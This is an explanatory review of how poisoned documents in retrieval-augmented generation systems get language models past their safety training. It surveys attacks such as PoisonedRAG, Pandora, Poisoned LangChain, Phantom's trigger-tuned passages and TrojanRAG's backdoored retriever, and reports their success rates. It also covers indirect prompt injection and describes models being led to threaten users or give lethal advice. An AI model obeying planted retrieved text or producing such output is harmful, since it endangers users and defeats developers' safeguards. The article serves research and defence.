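# Poisoned retrieved documents and the bypassing of language model safety training

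## How retrieval works and where poisoned text enters

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. A component called the retriever ranks documents from a collection, the corpus, by their relevance to the query. The system then gives the top few to the model along with the query. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) so that a model could use facts it had not memorised, and so that people could update those facts by replacing the corpus instead of retraining the model. Company chatbots and search engines that write summaries now work this way.

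Developers train most public models to refuse harmful requests, but the same openness may let someone who can add text to the corpus get a model with retrieved documents to produce content it would refuse to produce without them. A poisoned document is one that an attacker adds to the corpus so that retrieving it changes the model's output in the way the attacker wants.

### From corpus to prompt

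*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) follows the harmless question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" through such a system. The example corpus comes from Wikipedia and includes a passage on Sam Altman, who has led OpenAI since 2019, and another on Tim Cook, who became CEO of Apple in 2011.

Before it receives any queries, the system cuts the corpus into chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, split a 2024 copy at paragraph breaks and merged short paragraphs until each piece had at least 1,000 characters, which gave 20,464,398 pieces. OpenAI's file-search tool for developers defaults to chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that chunk size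 is a compromise, because large chunks blur their topic and small ones break up the meaning. Each chunk is then treated as a separate document, so a single planted paragraph competes on equal terms with a paragraph from a long article.

The next step is indexing, which stores the chunks in a searchable form. A dense retriever runs each chunk through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. A sparse retriever such as BM25, which An and colleagues used, scores each chunk by the query words it contains.

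When the question arrives, a dense retriever encodes it too and scores every chunk against it. In the notation of Zou and colleagues the score is

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where Q is the question, T a text, f_Q and f_T their encoders, and Sim a measure of closeness such as the dot product of the two vectors. The Altman passage should score well. The Cook passage also concerns a chief executive, but of the wrong company. Commercial systems add steps: OpenAI's tool rewrites the query, splits a complex one into several searches, runs keyword and semantic search together and reorders the results. Retrievers in general do not check facts, however. Mu and colleagues note that they rank by relevance alone.

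The retriever keeps only the k highest-ranked chunks, and k is small. An and colleagues used five, Lewis and colleagues trained with five or ten, and OpenAI's tool passes on at most 20 by default. A large corpus therefore offers little protection. When k is five, five poisoned chunks can keep twenty million clean chunks out of the answer by outranking them.

Finally the system joins the chunks, the question and a standing instruction into one prompt. An and colleagues write the whole process as

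r = G(i ⊕ D_k ⊕ q)

where q is the query, D_k the k retrieved documents, i the instruction (in their main set-up, to answer from the documents only), ⊕ the template that joins the parts, G the model and r its response. Without retrieval the expression shrinks to r = G(i′ ⊕ q), with a slightly different instruction. For the harmless question, D_k includes the Altman passage and r is "Sam Altman". An attacker who can write to the corpus controls some of D_k and nothing else in the formula. The template puts headings over the documents and the question, but the headings are themselves only text in the same input.

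The 2020 design differed in a way that bears on poisoning. Lewis and colleagues paired each document with the query separately and then added up the model's predictions, weighting each by how well its document had ranked. In one of their two versions, for input x, document z and output y,

p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

with the sum running over the top k documents. A document that barely made the list therefore had little weight. A single joined prompt has no such term, and how much each passage counts depends on the model. Nor does the output come only from the passages. The system that Lewis and colleagues built still answered 11.8% of questions correctly, on a standard set called Natural Questions, when no retrieved document contained the answer.

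### Safety training, refusal and jailbreaks

Safety training teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Developers show the model requests paired with acceptable replies, or ask people to compare replies and reward the model for producing the kind they prefer. An and colleagues observe that current methods are mostly designed for a question alone, whereas a RAG prompt asks the model to synthesise sources. Many services also add a guardrail, a separate classifier that filters harmful outputs.

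When An and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, for a guide to evading police in a car chase, it refused and offered help with something else. Across 5,592 harmful questions asked without documents, a model used as a safety judge rated only 0.3% of Llama-3-8B's responses unsafe. The judge agreed with a second judge 85% of the time, so small differences between such rates deserve some caution. A low rate also doesn't always mean that a model is safe. An and colleagues concluded that Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, appeared safe with retrieval because it read the documents poorly. It declined 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents it was given.

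A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Zou and colleagues give the stock example of a prompt that gets a model to answer "How to rob a bank?" Some jailbreaks use jailbreak framing, which is text, such as a role or a pretext, that makes the request seem legitimate. Others append a string that a search algorithm has tuned against the model. In both cases, the jailbreak text is normally in q, the user's own message. Poisoned retrieval puts it in the retrieved documents, D_k, and researchers have several theories about why this would make the model less likely to refuse.

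### The two conditions

PoisonedRAG targets factual answers rather than refusals, but it provides the usual account of what a poisoned document must do. The attacker chooses a target question and a target answer, such as "Tim Cook" for the question about OpenAI, and adds texts to the corpus so that the system gives that answer. Zou and colleagues assume the attacker can neither read the corpus nor query the model. In their black-box setting, the attacker also has no access to the retriever.

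Zou and colleagues derive two conditions from this. Under the retrieval condition, the poisoned text must rank among the top k for the target question, since otherwise it cannot affect the answer. Under the generation condition, the model must give the target answer when the poisoned text is the only text in its context. They define the generation condition this way because they reason that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside others. They call both conditions necessary, which is a little strong for the generation condition, because two texts might succeed only together. A text that succeeds alone may also fail when it is retrieved with four accurate passages.

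The two conditions can conflict. A bare copy of the question would rank at the top but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition. With five such texts per question added to 2,681,468 clean ones, the black-box attack produced the planted answer for 97% of target questions from Natural Questions. Wang, Wang and Wang (2026) reran the attack on the same question set in *RefineRAG* and got 54% with one older open model and 61% with another. Their lower figures do not refute the original result, because they counted only strict matches with the planted answer and were presenting a rival attack.

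The comparison also shows that text can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. One older method plants meaningless strings of characters tuned for ranking. The retriever often returned these strings, but they never produced the planted answer.

Some studies test retrieval only. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, added one poisoned rule to a corpus of 60 policy rules for military drones and robots, and the rule reached the model's context for 17 of 20 operator commands. They counted each retrieval as a success regardless of the model's response, and a rule is more likely to be among the three retrieved when the corpus has only 60. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, provided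 broader evidence that retrieval is vulnerable, testing 225 combinations of corpus, retriever, query and planted information in medical question answering. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested both retrieval and the model's answers with only one poisoned text per question, and reported better results than earlier attacks.

The attacker also needs a way to write to the corpus, which is often possible without breaking into a system. Zou and colleagues say an attacker could edit Wikipedia, publish fake news, host malicious websites or, as an insider, add files to a company's file store. They cite an earlier estimate, which they describe as conservative, that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Mu and colleagues describe attackers who post on public sites and wait for a crawler to index the text.

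None of these success rates measures refusals. Safety training does not prevent a model from naming the wrong chief executive, so a planted falsehood only has to prevail over competing passages and what the model already knows. A document meant to elicit a prohibited answer also has to overcome safety training. Zou and colleagues call jailbreaking orthogonal to their attack, and Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction. The retrieval condition is the same for harmful requests, but the generation condition needs separate evidence, because a 97% success rate on factual questions does not show how often a model would answer a harmful one.

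### What a document can contribute

A document that contains a prohibited answer can lead a model to give that answer when it would otherwise refuse, because the model only has to find and summarise it. Such documents need not look suspicious. An and colleagues found some in Wikipedia, mostly introductions to historically famous malware that could answer a request for malicious code.

A document can also supply jailbreak framing without an answer, so the harmful detail has to come from the model's own training. An and colleagues saw models add their own knowledge even when told to use only the documents.

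A retrieved document can also contain instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a model obeys instructions hidden in outside content, although the user did not give them. SC Media, a security trade publication, describes a harmless demonstration in which researchers used this technique to make Bing's chatbot deny that Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize. One document may combine these functions. Attacks such as Pandora and Poisoned LangChain planted harmful material for a model to retrieve.

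The difference between an answer-bearing document and an injected instruction matters for defence. An injection works only if the model treats data as a command. An answer-bearing document contains no commands, and the model uses it as source material, as the system's builder intended, so a model that never took orders from documents would still be exposed to it. Zou and colleagues add that detectors catch injected instructions fairly reliably, and that instructions written without regard to ranking may never be retrieved. The evidence conflicts on how well such instructions work once planted. Every baseline Zou and colleagues tried, including prompt injection, stayed below 70% on Natural Questions, while in tests by Wang and colleagues injection reached 75% to 80% and beat PoisonedRAG. Instructions are also harder to tell apart from source material in some systems. The legitimate documents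 that Solanki and colleagues worked with are rules telling machines what to do, so a poisoned rule looks like a legitimate one.

Planting a false fact is a different kind of attack. The user asks an innocent question that the model would have answered anyway, and the harm is that the answer is wrong, whereas an answer-bearing document is more dangerous the more accurate it is. Researchers do not always use separate terms for these cases. Mu and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for text that leads a model to misleading, biased or harmful content chosen in advance, and they classify injections and jailbreaks carried by outside data as "indirect attacks". According to an OECD summary, the 2025 attack taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST lists indirect prompt injection separately from misuse violations.

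### Who wants the harmful output

Studies also differ in who is after the prohibited text, and their results mean different things accordingly.

In some attacks, the person who wants the output supplies the documents, either by uploading files as a user or by building a chatbot around them, and uses retrieval as a route for a jailbreak. Getting the text retrieved is easy, because the same person can choose both the documents and the question, but the attack may gain them little. Someone who uploads a complete answer already has it, and the model adds at most a clearer or better organised version. The user could get something new if the documents contain jailbreak framing that draws out what the model learned in training. A builder who publishes the chatbot can also pass the material on to people who never had the files.

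In other attacks, a third party poisons the documents and an innocent user receives the result. Zou and colleagues assume this arrangement. The attacker never sees the conversation, and has to anticipate the question and get the poisoned text ranked above honest text. An innocent user seldom asks for anything a model would refuse, so the poisoned document has to bring harmful content into the answer to an ordinary question. Otherwise, it has no effect until a user does ask for such content.

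A corpus can also contain harmful material without having been attacked. An and colleagues asked eleven models harmful questions and attached unaltered Wikipedia passages. Most of the models gave markedly more unsafe responses than they had without documents, even though only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer. Keeping attackers out of the corpus would not have prevented this increase.

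## Attacks that planted harmful material for the model to retrieve

In the first well-documented attacks aimed at prohibited answers, researchers built their own corpora, filled them with harmful material, and questioned chatbots that could search them. The chatbots often gave answers that the same models refused to give without the corpora. The effect was large, but its cause is unclear because the researchers changed several things at once.

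### Pandora

Early in 2024, Deng, Liu and colleagues described such an attack in *PANDORA*. They targeted custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that subscribers can set up with instructions and uploaded files and then publish for others. By their account, a custom GPT sorted the uploaded files mostly by name. For each question, it decided whether to look anything up and, if so, retrieved text from only one file. The attacker supplied every file, so the planted text did not have to outrank legitimate material to be retrieved.

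Deng and colleagues gathered material that broke OpenAI's rules, some from web searches and some from a model with little content moderation. They edited it to make filters less likely to catch it, and saved it as one file per topic. They also gave the chatbot standing instructions to search the files before answering any question, then revise and extend what it found using its own knowledge.

They gave two reasons to expect the attack to succeed. Language models tend to write text that fits the text they are given, and OpenAI, in their view, screened users' messages for jailbreaks but did not screen retrieved files in the same way. They did not test either reason separately and left the causes of the attack's success for later work.

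For the test, the researchers built four chatbots, each for one kind of prohibited content, and wrote ten questions for each chatbot. They read every response themselves and counted it as a success only if it was relevant to the question and gave comprehensive, detailed instructions or explanations. They also asked ordinary ChatGPT the same questions for comparison.

| Set-up | Adult | Harmful and abusive | Privacy violation | Illegal | Average |
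|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question only | 1% | 2% | 6% | 3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5, custom GPT with planted files | 58% | 62% | 78% | 59% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4, question only | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4, custom GPT with planted files | 19% | 23% | 56% | 41% | 34.8% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success rates on GPT-4 to better safety training. The rate was 39 percentage points lower than on GPT-3.5 for both adult content and abusive content, but only 22 points lower for privacy violations and 18 for illegal content. The GPT-4 figures are also more realistic, because builders could use GPT-3.5 only while designing a custom GPT, and the public used the released version through GPT-4.

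The number of tests used to calculate each percentage is unclear. Deng and colleagues write in one place that they ran the experiment in five rounds, which would make 50 tests per category, and in another that they repeated each question ten times, which would make 100. The percentages fit the second account, since 50 tests can produce only even percentages and the table has several odd ones. The experiment was small because OpenAI allowed only 40 queries every three hours at the time, and Deng and colleagues call it preliminary.

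Asking the same question ten times is also less informative than asking ten different questions. If each question tended to either always work or always fail, the 34.8% for GPT-4 would in effect come from about 40 independent observations, with a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way. Even then, the gap between 34.8% and 1.0% is far too wide to be due to chance.

### Poisoned LangChain

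A few months later, in *Poisoned LangChain*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried a similar attack on software that organisations run themselves. LangChain is a popular toolkit for connecting language models to collections of documents. They used it through ChatChat, an open-source application, because many private chatbots are built on it. They call their attack the first indirect jailbreak, although Pandora had already appeared.

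The researchers tested six models: two versions of Zhipu's ChatGLM, iFlytek's Xinghuo 3.5, Alibaba's Qwen-14B-Chat, Baidu's Ernie 3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 7B. The harmful material fell into three categories, with ten texts in each. They ran 20 rounds. Averaged over the six models, the attack succeeded 88.56% of the time for incitement to dangerous behaviour, 79.04% for misuse of chemicals and 82.69% for illegal discrimination. When they asked the models directly, the average success rates were 15.39%, 12.33% and 6.03%.

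Each planted document gave the model a role to play, a requirement about how to respond, and partly disguised harmful text. The documents therefore combined an answer with an ordinary jailbreak, and the high success rates were achieved with the two together.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues put keywords from everyday questions into the planted documents, so that users could retrieve one without asking for anything harmful. In their example, a user's question happened to contain a keyword, and the system replied with advice that could kill anyone who followed it.

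For dangerous behaviour, the attack worked best on Xinghuo 3.5, at 98.5%, and worst on Llama 2, at 71.5%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that weaker models were harder to attack because they could not interpret the disguised text. Gemma-7B's apparent safety in the tests by An and colleagues had a similar explanation.

These figures are less trustworthy than Pandora's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues define the attack success rate as successes divided by queries, but do not explain who or what decided that a response was a success. The reported rates also do not match the experiment's design. Ten texts and 20 rounds make 200 tests for each model and category, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, but only five of the 18 attack rates are. One of the direct rates is 0.19%, which would take more than 500 tests to produce.

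Llama 2 also accounts for much of the direct average. Without any documents, it gave harmful answers to 57.14% of the chemical questions, while the other five models averaged about 3.4%. The planted documents raised Llama 2's rate by only ten percentage points, to 67.21%, and raised the others' rates by far more. Meta released Llama 2 both with and without safety training, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues do not specify which version they used. If they used the version without safety training, its results are not evidence about how to bypass that training.

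The direct comparison is also hard to interpret because Wang, Zhang and colleagues report using "the same questions" for it, which could mean either of two sets. If these were the everyday questions containing keywords, a model without documents had nothing to refuse, so its low score would not be evidence that safety training was working. If they were openly harmful questions, the comparison makes more sense, but the attack rates do not show how often an innocent user would receive a harmful answer.

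### Separating the text from the channel

Both teams compared a system that had harmful documents with a model that had only a question. The first system differed in at least two ways, either of which might explain the result. Its prompt contained harmful text, and that text arrived through retrieval. A user who pasted the same material into a message and asked for a summary might have got the same answer, in which case the attack would be an ordinary jailbreak delivered through retrieval.

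A third difference is that Pandora altered the instruction i as well as the documents D_k in the earlier formula, r = G(i ⊕ D_k ⊕ q). The builder's instructions told the chatbot to search first and then expand on whatever it found, while ordinary ChatGPT had no such instructions. These instructions may account for some of the effect that Deng and colleagues attribute to the files. A third party normally controls only part of D_k, so Pandora's success rates could overstate what such an attacker would achieve.

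A two-by-two test would separate the effect of the harmful text from the effect of the channel that delivers it. The experimenter would keep the question, model and standing instruction the same, and vary whether the harmful text is present and whether added material reaches the model in the user's message or as a retrieved document. Each team tested two of these four conditions.

| | Harmful text absent | Harmful text present |
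|---|---|---|
| User's message | Both teams: bare question | Neither team |
| Retrieved documents | Neither team | Both teams: planted documents |

If p(c, t) is the attack success rate for channel c and text t, where U is the user's message, D the document channel, 1 means that the text is present and 0 that it is absent, then the extra effect of retrieval is

R = [p(D, 1) − p(D, 0)] − [p(U, 1) − p(U, 0)]

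The first bracket is the text's effect when it arrives in a document, and the second is its effect when the user sends it. If R is close to zero, the two effects are about the same. A positive R would mean that the model resists the text less when it comes from a document than when it comes from the user, and a negative R would mean the opposite.

Pandora's result for GPT-3.5 is compatible with almost any value of R. Deng and colleagues measured p(D, 1) at 64.3% and p(U, 0) at 3.0%. Suppose that harmless files would also have given 3.0%. R would then be about 4 percentage points if the harmful text had succeeded 60% of the time in the user's message, and about 54 points if it had succeeded 10% of the time.

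Experiments with planted text need a comparison condition with harmless documents, because An and colleagues saw unsafe responses rise even with unaltered Wikipedia passages. Without this condition, an experimenter would credit the planted text with an effect that any retrieved document might have had. The condition is easy to leave out because people don't expect a harmless document to produce a harmful answer. The harmless documents should be about as long as the harmful ones, since length may also matter.

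The experimenter would also have to make sure that the planted document reached the prompt, because otherwise a failed search would look like a refusal. They could measure the effect of instructions like Pandora's by running all four conditions twice, once with the builder's instructions and once with neutral ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues came close to filling one of the empty cells while preparing their documents. They asked a model with safety training to repeat each harmful text, and apparently kept texts that it refused to repeat. So at least one model refused this material in a user's message. But they do not name the model or report how often it refused, and they sent the texts without the framing they later added. The finished documents, with that framing, might have worked just as well in a user's message.

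Planted documents could still do harm even if R were low. An outsider who can edit a web page usually can't write a user's message, so documents are that attacker's only way to reach the model. Developers could use R to tell whether they need to train models specifically to resist harmful documents, or whether better resistance to jailbreaks in general would be enough.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PIDP-Attack*, made one of the few comparisons between attacks through the query and attacks through the corpus, although they tested for wrong answers instead of harmful ones. They added a short injected instruction to the user's query, planted false passages in the corpus, or did both. The instruction alone produced the chosen wrong answer 45.8% of the time on average, and the combination did so 98.1% of the time. They observed that a model often ignores an instruction in the query when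 none of the retrieved passages were planted.

The paper's 92% figure for planted passages alone comes from PoisonedRAG, which needs to know the question in advance, while the paper's own attack is meant to work on any question. The two channels also carried different text, with a command in the query and false evidence in the documents. The figures suggest that the two routes reinforce each other, but they don't show what the same text would do in each.

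### Attacks that act only on chosen queries

Pandora was meant to work on any question about its topic. Other attacks stay inactive until a query contains a particular word or phrase, called a trigger, so an administrator who tests the system with ordinary questions will see nothing wrong.

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, did this with a single planted document. Their trigger is a name that users would type anyway, such as a brand or a celebrity. The planted passage has one part for the retriever, one part that weakens the model's refusal, and a command that states what the attacker wants. To build the first part, a search algorithm tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

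L = (1/n) Σ_j [Sim(p, q_j) − Sim(p, q_j ⊕ t)]

Here p is the planted passage, q_j is one of n ordinary queries, t is the trigger, and Sim measures closeness, as before. L falls when the passage moves away from ordinary queries and towards the same queries with the trigger added. Something like this seems necessary, because when Chaudhari and colleagues simply repeated the trigger in the passage, the retriever never ranked the passage high enough to return it.

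Phantom had several goals, including harmful behaviour. Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether a planted passage could make a model insult or threaten to kill a user who mentioned BMW in an ordinary question. They regarded this as a double task, because the model has to stop answering the question and also break its safety training. They used 25 queries, repeated the experiment three times and read the outputs by hand. Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot based on Meta's Llama, insulted the user in 52% of cases, and Llama-3-8B threatened the user in 28%. The retriever failed to return the planted passage for only 2.7% of queries, in a corpus of more than eight million passages.

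Chaudhari and colleagues also planted the command without the part that weakens refusal, and both rates fell to zero. This is a cleaner comparison than Pandora's or Poisoned LangChain's because the channel and the command stayed the same. For these two models and two commands, retrieval alone was not enough to get past safety training. The attack also needed a strong jailbreak, which took more search steps and a longer string than the other goals had required.

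Sui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) met a milder form of the same resistance in *CtrlRAG*. When a retrieved document bluntly ordered a model to give a hostile opinion, the model often replied that it could not give a biased answer. So safety training does affect how models respond to retrieved text, at least when that text is an obvious command. The answer-bearing documents in Pandora may have worked better because they presented the harmful text as reference material. Nobody has compared the two kinds of document on the same models, and the difference could also come from the age of the models or from the builder's instructions.

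Phantom's results on harmful behaviour come from only two small models, and the attacker could inspect the inner workings of both the retriever and the model to tune the passage. Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked Chat with RTX, a commercial Nvidia program that answers questions about a user's own files. That attack did not require inside knowledge of the program's model, but they used it only to slant opinions and expose documents.

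*TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker control of the retriever. The attacker trains a retriever to match questions containing a trigger with planted documents and to treat all other questions normally, then publishes it with a corpus for others to download. This makes it much easier to get planted documents retrieved than in Phantom, where the attacker can only change the text of a passage.

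In one of Cheng and colleagues' three scenarios, someone asks a harmful question that contains a trigger, and the retriever supplies a planted text to help the model answer. They tested five models and used GPT-4 as the safety judge. The share of harmful responses ranged from 29% to 92% with triggers reserved for the attacker, and from 24% to 90% with triggers that an ordinary user might type. Without retrieval, the models refused the same kind of question more than 96% of the time, and fewer than 10% of responses were harmful.

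Even the most resistant model therefore did worse with the planted text. This comparison has the same gap as the earlier ones, because the control was again a bare question. The results also varied widely between models. Cheng and colleagues describe Vicuna and Gemma as easy to jailbreak in this way, and Llama 2 and ChatGLM as strongly aligned. The effect of planted text evidently depends a good deal on how a developer trained the model.

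*BadRAG* by Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), which describes a third attack of this family, gives no comparable rate for harmful answers. Other papers on poisoning, such as *SilentRetrieval* (2026), cite it mainly as an attack on retrieval.

### CtrlRAG and the more recent attacks

*CtrlRAG* appears to contain the broadest evidence that poisoned retrieval can produce harmful answers. Sui and colleagues assembled 740 harmful requests on topics from violence and self-harm to misinformation and copyright infringement. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models, with a method that combines a role with an emotional tone. The success rate ranged from 43.6% on GPT-4-Turbo to 97.5% on the open model GLM4-9B, and averaged 77.7%, compared with 47.3% for the next best method.

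But these tests almost certainly did not use retrieval. Although Sui and colleagues never state outright that they prompted the models directly, their description of the set-up mentions no corpus or retriever. They reached the commercial models through the developers' ordinary interfaces and ran the open ones on a workstation. All the rival methods they compared are jailbreaks that a user types into a prompt. They present the tests as a sign that their way of writing instructions "can be effectively extended" to jailbreaks, which is a claim about how the instructions are worded, not how they reach the model.

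In one of the same paper's retrieval experiments, planted documents led models to give false answers to a set of factual questions from web searches, with success rates of 88% to 92%. In the other, they made the models' answers more negative in tone. Neither experiment involved requests that a model would normally refuse, so the results can't be combined with the 77.7% figure to conclude that planted documents jailbreak current models three times out of four.

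The 77.7% success rate still shows that role and emotion, the kind of framing that Poisoned LangChain put into documents, can work very well in a user's message. Direct requests to the same 11 models succeeded between 1.7% and 20.3% of the time. So when a planted document contains such framing, an experimenter can't assume that retrieval explains the result.

The other recent attacks described so far, such as *RefineRAG* and *PIDP-Attack*, are also mostly designed to produce false answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues say that jailbreaks are "less common in such settings" because a RAG system answers solely from its documents. This explanation is doubtful, since An and colleagues found that models draw on their own knowledge even when told not to, and a model that relied only on its documents would still repeat any harmful content in them.

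Surveys reflect the same emphasis. Mu and colleagues reviewed 152 papers and found that data poisoning was the largest topic in the literature on RAG security, at 28.4%. They chose data poisoning, attacks on ranking and the reconstruction of private text from its vectors as the most severe threats to cover in detail, and left out jailbreaks carried by outside data. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) does list the retrieval of hostile text as a way around safety training, but cites only one source for this.

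Research on jailbreaks and research on poisoning may be drawing closer together. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which presents an attack that plants text only once, draws on both. The attack studies that measured harmful answers through retrieval have so far used models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 3. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the reported rates establish that planted documents could defeat safety training, but not how often they would do so in a system built today.

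### What the model adds

When the planted document already contains the answer, a harmful response might be little more than a copy. A success rate does not distinguish responses that repeat the document word for word from those in which the model worked out something harmful that the document lacked.

Poisoned LangChain planted documents with instructions to repeat the harmful text and do nothing else. The model only had to restore the disguised text to readable form. The attack is therefore poor evidence that retrieval makes dangerous knowledge easier to get, but it does show a failure of safety training, because the models produced text that they would normally refuse to write.

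Pandora required more of the chatbot, which had to revise the retrieved material and extend it from its own knowledge. The judges accepted only detailed answers, but the detail could have come from the files, which Deng and colleagues had filled with material from search engines and another model. They did not compare the responses with the files, so we cannot tell how much of the detail GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 supplied.

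A model's synthesis could be more useful than its sources even if it adds no facts. Someone with forty pages of scattered and partly wrong notes might benefit from a model that picks out the relevant parts, puts them in order and answers follow-up questions. The model can add little to a clean set of instructions from the web.

The more serious case is elaboration, in which the model adds dangerous details from its own training. A researcher could look for this by listing the harmful details in each response and crossing out those found in the retrieved text. A subject expert would then have to check the rest, since the model may have invented details that are wrong.

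Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge harm and also counted how often a response exactly matched the harmful content of the retrieved text. Across five models, the match rate was 15% to 61% with the attacker's triggers and 9% to 69% with the user's. Judged harm reached higher in both cases, up to about 90%, so some harmful responses probably reworded the planted text or went beyond it. Subtracting the match rates from the harm rates would not give the share of new material, because both are ranges over several models and because rewording lowers the match rate without adding anything dangerous.

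Phantom is the clearest case of a model producing harmful content itself. The planted passage told Llama-3-8B to threaten the user but contained no threat, so the model had to write one. The experiment shows that a planted document can make a model write something it would otherwise refuse to write. But a threat takes no specialist knowledge, so it's still unclear whether a document could extract technical information in the same way. Later controlled experiments used documents that contained the answer to test the effect of supplied content more carefully.

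Some attackers want to deliver harmful answers to other people, for example through a published custom GPT. Someone who downloads a poisoned retriever also unknowingly passes its contents on to their own users. Wang, Zhang and colleagues worry that children and people with cognitive impairments might act on dangerous advice that appears in reply to an everyday question. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation* raises a similar concern about schools, where teaching systems retrieve passages from textbooks and problem sets for pupils. A pupil could receive dangerous advice without asking for it, and the advice would do as much harm if the model copied it word for word from a planted page as if the model wrote it.

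## Controlled tests of which documents make models answer harmful questions

The attack studies compared a model given harmful documents with a model given none. Other researchers have compared several kinds of document, including harmless ones, using the same questions for each. They agree that a document containing the answer makes a harmful response much more likely, but disagree about whether harmless documents also do so.

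### Harmful questions with ordinary Wikipedia passages

An and colleagues asked models 5,592 harmful questions, each with and without Wikipedia passages, and planted no documents. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled the responses. With the passages, Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The rate stayed low for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for Gemma-7B, which had poor reading comprehension.

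An and colleagues also classed each retrieved set as unsafe if it contained a harmful answer and safe otherwise. The overall rate for Llama-3-8B breaks down as follows.

| Retrieved set | Share of questions | Unsafe responses within the group | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 94.7% | 7.9% | 7.48 points |
| Unsafe | 5.3% | 31.5% | 1.67 points |
| All | 100% | 9.2% | 9.15 points |

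The last column multiplies the two before it:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.48% + 1.67% ≈ 9.2%

Safe documents therefore preceded 81.8% (7.48 / 9.15) of the unsafe responses. Models were four times as likely to respond unsafely after an unsafe set of documents as after a safe one, but there were 18 safe sets for every unsafe one.

Some of this increase is easy to attribute to retrieval, because each question was tested both with and without documents. Without documents, Llama-3-8B gave about 17 unsafe responses. Even if all 17 came from the roughly 5,296 questions that later received safe sets, the starting rate for those questions was 0.3%, and adding documents raised it by at least 7.6 percentage points. If all 17 came from the roughly 296 questions that later received unsafe sets, their starting rate was 5.7%, and the rise was at least 25 points. The choice of questions can't explain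 either increase, but the slightly different instruction in the prompt might explain part of both, as might a judge that treats a summary of documents differently from an ordinary reply.

The 23.6-point difference between the two groups (31.5% minus 7.9%) is much harder to interpret. The retriever did not choose at random which questions received harmful documents, so the difference is not a reliable estimate of the effect of replacing a safe set with a harmful one, as poisoning would. Most of the harmful passages were about malware, and a model that is more willing to discuss malware than, say, kidnapping would score higher on the questions that received those passages, whatever documents it was given.

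Let H be the questions that received harmful sets and S the questions that received safe ones. Write Y_h(H) for the unsafe rate on H with harmful documents, Y_s(H) for the rate on the same questions with safe documents, and Y_s(S) for the rate on S with safe documents. Then

Y_h(H) − Y_s(S) = [Y_h(H) − Y_s(H)] + [Y_s(H) − Y_s(S)]

The left side is the observed 23.6 points. The first bracket on the right is the effect of the harmful documents, and the second is the difference between the two groups of questions. An and colleagues could not separate the two because they did not measure Y_s(H), the rate of unsafe responses to the malware-type questions with safe documents. The harmful documents would have added 11.5 points if that rate were 20%, and 29.5 points if it were 2%.

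Even a clean estimate of the first bracket would cover only harmful text that happens to be in Wikipedia. An attacker can write a document for one question, add jailbreak framing and plant several copies, and can also change how often harmful documents are retrieved. If the two rates for Llama-3-8B stayed the same, harmful documents would account for half of all unsafe responses once they appeared in 20% of retrieved sets, so the 81.8% figure can't be applied to a poisoned corpus. That figure also depends on accurate document labels, because a set containing a harmful answer that the labelling missed would be counted as safe.

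Although retrieval made some models more likely to answer plain harmful questions, An and colleagues found that it made existing adversarial suffixes, the tuned strings that some jailbreaks append to a question, less effective. Two likely reasons are that retrieved documents change the input the suffix was tuned for, and that the suffix, as part of the query, can change which documents the retriever returns. The result is only weak evidence about attackers who control the documents. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari and colleagues put the tuned string in the planted passage, so changes in the user's wording don't alter it.

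### Passages written to answer the question

In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) tested a corpus much closer to a poisoned one. They had a language model write an answer to each of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and mixed the resulting 1,796 passages with Wikipedia. A dense retriever called NV-Embed supplied up to ten passages per request to three models with safety training. All three gave harmful responses more often. With ten passages, a version of Llama Guard flagged 67.12% of Llama-3-8B's responses.

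The 67.12% rate is about twice the 31.5% that An and colleagues found for the same model with unsafe Wikipedia sets. Purpose-written answers are probably more effective, because an encyclopedia article may cover only part of a harmful request and mix it with other facts. But the two studies also used different requests, retrievers and numbers of passages, so the difference between the rates does not measure how much more effective purpose-written answers are.

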